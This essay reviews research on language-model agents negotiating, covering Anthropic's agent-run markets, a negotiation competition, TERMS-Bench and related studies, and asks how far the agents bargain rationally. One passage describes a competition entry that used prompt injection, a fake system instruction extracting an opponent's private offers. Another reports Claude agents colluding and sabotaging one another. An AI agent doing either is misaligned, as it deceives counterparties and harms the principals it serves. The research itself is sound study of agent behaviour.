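Researchers have run a few hundred thousand negotiations in which language models bargain with one another or with simulated opponents. Each model has written instructions and some way to make and accept offers. When two models bargain over a price, they nearly always reach a deal. This is weaker evidence about rational bargainers than it seems, because the models often reach agreement by making concessions that an expected-utility maximiser would not make.

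### A market run by agents

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents run a second-hand market for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent with $100 to spend then traded for that person in a chat channel, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total, and people later met to exchange the goods. Perhaps nobody wanted the unsold items at a price their owners would accept, so those items aren't necessarily evidence of deadlock.

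One sale of a folding bike illustrates how the agents bargained. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, said it wanted a bike and had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. By stating its budget before anyone had named a price, the buyer's agent gave away private information that a self-interested buyer should protect. Splitting the difference between two opening bids has no special standing in bargaining theory, but people often do it, and both agents treated it as fair.

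Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market, in which the deals were not carried out. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. When Haiku sold the folding bike to the same buyer, it got only $38.

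(Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because the two groups of deals may have covered different items.)

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a balanced deal, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell when their agent bargains badly, they have less reason to replace it, and competition may improve negotiators more slowly than one would expect.

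People's instructions on how to bargain made surprisingly little difference. Some asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start low and negotiate hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for nearly all of the gain. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices or on the chance of a sale. With only 69 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

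Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up, looked more closely at how well the agents knew the people they represented. Employees in six offices each offered a book, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is reasonable, but an agent that is only slightly better than guessing will often try to get the wrong book.

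The book market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, rather than because they traded badly. An agreement between two agents may therefore create less surplus than either agent thinks. In the earlier market, for example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Friendly and ruthless agents

Anthropic's employees were trading with colleagues and had little reason to be ruthless. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University ran a competition in which the agents' designers had more to gain from ruthlessness. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that people from over 40 countries entered agents, which competed in a round-robin of more than 180,000 negotiations. The scenarios ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues to settle.

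One entry, called The Art of the Deal, was instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and so many of its talks ended in impasse that it struggled to claim much value. Like human responders who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, these opponents made ruthlessness unprofitable. Some may have had a minimum they would accept, as the winning entry did, so their refusals need not have expressed anything like resentment. But this is one agent among many, and we can't infer from its record how often two agents that are firm but not ruthless would deadlock.

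Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, and they didn't have to be generous to do so. The designer of Therapist 2.0 told it to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Warm entries may have had other good features too, so the comparison doesn't prove that tone was the cause. If it was, the models that gave better terms to a friendly opponent were departing from the formal definition of rationality, unless they could infer something from the tone about what the opponent would accept.

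The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to reason step by step. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked out its objectives, how much each issue mattered, and when to walk away. Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, cheated by sending the other agent what looked like a system instruction. The message asked the agent to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answer.

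Prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a model reads, undermines the assumption that bargainers can keep information private. It could lead to fewer deadlocks but a very unequal split of the gains, as when a seller knows the buyer's exact valuation. It also gives developers a reason to make their agents suspicious of any request for information, which could make honest disclosure harder to arrange.

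### What greater capability does

More capable agents waste less of the joint gain from a negotiation, but they also take more from weaker agents, according to *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The paper covers over 5,000 games in which more than 30 models had to divide items, bargain over a treaty or decide together how to spend a public budget. It measures capability with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

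When one side upgrades its agent, the other side can end up worse off even if the pair wastes less. Suppose two equally capable agents waste 10 of 100 units and get 45 each. One side then upgrades. The pair now wastes only 4 units, but the stronger agent takes 60 per cent of the remaining 96, which gives it 57.6 and leaves the other with 38.4. The total grows by 6 units, but the weaker side loses 6.6.

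Play turned from fair to exploitative at a point within the range of current frontier models. Treaty bargaining was more robust to differences in capability than the other two games. If both sides can buy the same agent, exploitation is less of a danger, and the better joint results are a reason for optimism. Those results are weaker evidence about commitment races, which equally capable agents can also enter.

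Letting models reason for longer before they answered did not reliably improve their results. This is a little surprising given NegoMate's victory. Perhaps telling it what to think about helped more than making it think for longer, since a model can reason at length without working out when it should walk away.

### Bargaining against a known optimum

When two models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether one did badly because of its own mistakes or because the other negotiated well. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the scaling study) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces one side with a simulator whose rules the researchers know exactly.

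The model plays either the buyer or the seller of a single item and takes turns with the simulator proposing prices. The simulator has a secret limit, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 80, any price in between benefits both. A buyer that pays 50 gets 30 of the 40 units of surplus, or 75 per cent. In a third of each model's 1,800 negotiations, no price suited both sides and the model should have left without a deal. Only one of the thirteen models ever made a deal in these cases, and it did so once in 600 negotiations.

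The table gives results for the negotiations in which a deal was possible.

| Negotiator | Reached a deal | Share of surplus when it did | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |

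The fixed rule gives up 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. It beat GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model included for comparison. All the other models reached a deal more than 93 per cent of the time, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro almost always reached a deal and received about half of the surplus.

GLM-5.1 bargained harder than Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to close about one deal in twenty, but its average result was nearly the same. A principal would hardly care which of the two it used, but the other side would, because it also loses its whole share whenever a deal fails.

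Zhang and colleagues also computed the best policy against the simulator. The top models got about three-quarters of what that policy would get, so the policy must take roughly 90 per cent of the surplus. It can take that much only because the simulator never raises its demands during a negotiation and walks away only from offers that are worse for it than no deal. Two agents that had learned to expect 90 per cent from opponents like this would make incompatible demands when they met. The high agreement rates in TERMS-Bench are therefore weak evidence of how two determined agents would fare against each other.

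The ranking of the models seems fairly robust. When the researchers retested eleven of them with prices from 831 real Amazon products, the order hardly changed.

### Information that the models fail to use

TERMS-Bench includes a fairly direct test of formal rationality. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has accurate starting beliefs and faces an opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Extra information can't make it do worse on average, because it could always ignore the information. (Information can hurt in a commitment race, but only because the opponent anticipates how the agent will respond to it.)

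Some versions of the simulator sent messages that hinted at its stance, while matching versions sent neutral ones. All thirteen models got a smaller share of the surplus when the messages contained hints. The loss ranged from about 1 unit in 100 for GPT-5.4 to about 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine of the models. The researchers attribute the losses to friendly messages leading models to concede too much and pressure making their play brittle. The effect of friendly messages would also help explain why the warm agents did so well in the MIT competition.

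After every round, each model also estimated the simulator's limit, urgency and stance. These estimates should have improved over ten rounds of offers, but for every frontier model the error stayed level or grew. In another version of the test, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct probabilities in each round. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of the best policy. The gap disappeared when they told the model the simulator's actual limit, urgency and stance.

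Claude Opus 4.7 could bargain very well when it knew the facts, but it gained almost nothing from knowing the probabilities, which is where expected-utility maximisation should help most. The model's shortcomings don't explain all of the difference, because even an ideal negotiator would do better with certain knowledge than with probabilities. Also, a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its offers.

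Models show a similar weakness when they negotiate over several issues. Suppose early delivery is worth 10 to a buyer and costs the seller 2. The buyer could offer to pay 5 more for early delivery, which would leave the buyer 5 better off and the seller 3. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that models can mostly state what the other side wants but don't reliably use this to build such trades. They made concessions from one turn to the next, often got little in return, and let the opening offers shape the result. Requiring them to spell out each proposed exchange in a template made their offers clearer but no more effective.

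Two agents like this may sign a contract that leaves part of the surplus unclaimed, and an agreement rate would still count it as a success.

### Delay and instructed patience

Rational bargainers should also agree quickly when delay shrinks the surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models with private information bargain over supply deals and compared them with ideal Bayesian bargainers. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers, and the delay destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the surplus, depending on how patient the parties were.

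A couple of extra rounds can matter a lot. If each round of delay shrinks the remaining surplus by 10 per cent, two parties that agree in the third round instead of the first lose 19 per cent of the original surplus. Very fast agents would lose much less, unless they were harming each other while they negotiated.

The 95.4 per cent is also notable because self-interested parties get at most about 84 per cent of the possible gain in the uniform case of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The settings differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But parties can beat the theorem's limit if they exploit their private information less than would be in their own interest, and the models' behaviour elsewhere makes it plausible that they did so here.

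Liang and Xu found that a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability. The patience that a firm told its agent to show had an even bigger influence, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's factors could explain. Even a firm that badly needs a deal this week can tell its agent to bargain as if it had all year. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so firms could not safely tell every agent to be as patient as possible.

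Here an instruction strongly affected the division, whereas Anthropic found in both its markets that the choice of model mattered more. The kinds of instruction may explain the difference. "Negotiate hard" leaves the model to work out what that means, while a stated level of patience bears directly on which offers to refuse. Project Deal fits this explanation, since sellers gained from setting a higher asking price but not from requesting an aggressive style.

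On a small scale, firms can therefore already do what economists expect principals to do with delegates, though the setting alone is not a credible commitment.

### Training agents to bargain harder

Older models also tended to give ground. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, statistical programs that update their estimates by the rules of probability, and agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The statistical programs captured the most surplus. The GPT-4o agents could match people's results, but they did so by making concessions that the other side was likely to accept, while people traded within limits set by fairness.

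Developers can train a model to negotiate better. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, that learned from rewards based on the economic result of each negotiation. The model progressed from naive bargaining to skilled persuasion and got more than twice the surplus of much larger general models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also remained effective against stronger opponents it had not met in training and against hostile ones, which often defeated the general models.

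This makes it risky to predict future agreement rates from the behaviour of general assistants. An agent trained against opponents that usually concede will learn to expect concessions. If two firms train their agents separately this way, both agents could bind themselves in the 60–40 example. Training against other tough agents might instead make an agent cautious, as the poor results of The Art of the Deal suggest. The outcome depends heavily on which opponents each developer chooses, and no developer can be sure what its rivals have chosen.

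### Markets with many agents

Some economists hope that AI agents will avoid deadlock by trying many possible partners at once. Microsoft Research's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, offers some early evidence. One set of experiments included 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for restaurants and other businesses. With perfect search, models such as GPT-5 came close to the best possible result for customers.

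When customers' agents could see 100 search results instead of 3, customers' welfare fell under most models. Under Claude Sonnet 4, it dropped from 1,800 to 600 on the simulation's scale. A longer list would not hurt a perfectly rational agent, because it could stop reading after the third result. The agents were also open to manipulation. These models were from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but access to more partners is of little use to an agent that chooses badly among them.

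Larger groups bring other difficulties. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another's work. It observes that agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool that takes a request and returns a result, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. High-stakes bargaining would involve such peers. Collusion also shows that two agents can easily agree on something that harms their principals.

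### How close present models are to formal rationality

Present models are not formally rational bargainers. They usually respect their own limits, and the best play close to optimally when told the facts. But informative hints or a longer list of options can make models do worse on average, which would not happen to an expected-utility maximiser that had accurate beliefs and wanted only its own share. Other studies have found circular preferences, and DiGiovanni's informal impression is that models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements. A model that can explain Nash's solution may not use it when making its own offers.

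Most of these failures make agreement more likely, because a model that concedes too early or reveals its budget is easy to reach a deal with. The near-perfect agreement rates are therefore not evidence that rational agents rarely deadlock, since these agents don't bargain rationally. If developers made their agents more consistent and more focused on their principals' share of the gains, each agent would bargain better, but agreement rates might fall.

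In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, from those that open high and hold firm to those that accept almost anything. Every model kept its style against every kind of simulator. This is poor adaptation, but it could work rather like a commitment. An opponent that recognised a model known for holding firm would have good reason to concede, even if the model had not bound itself to anything. Two models with this reputation would face the same problem as two obstinate bargainers.

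Experiments of this kind also leave much open. In Project Deal, people risked $100 and some unwanted belongings. The closest an AI system came to bargaining for itself was when an owner let their agent spend up to $5 on a gift of its own choosing, and it picked 19 ping-pong balls. Nothing in that market resembled a negotiation over a successor's goals, where one failure could matter more than thousands of successful sales. A model that fails to agree in 1 per cent of price negotiations may have a different chance of deadlock in a crisis.

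All the agents in that market were also versions of Claude, with the same developer and much the same training in being helpful. Models from different providers reached agreement almost as reliably in the supply-chain negotiations, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation. But those models had still learned from similar human writing, and their developers had probably trained them all to be agreeable. Agents that rival governments trained to be tough might have neither advantage.

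The largest gap is that neither Project Deal nor TERMS-Bench let an agent bind itself to a demand before the talks or read the other side's decision procedure. Theorists expect these abilities to produce both the worst deadlocks and the best remedies. A simple test would have two models play the 60–40 example in two versions, one in which a clash leaves both with nothing and one in which it leaves each with 30 units. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, expected-utility maximisers bind themselves more often in the second version. A model that stayed flexible in both versions would probably be following a habit of fairness or agreeableness that further training could remove. A model that bound itself more often when clashes were less harmful would be responding to the incentive that drives commitment races.
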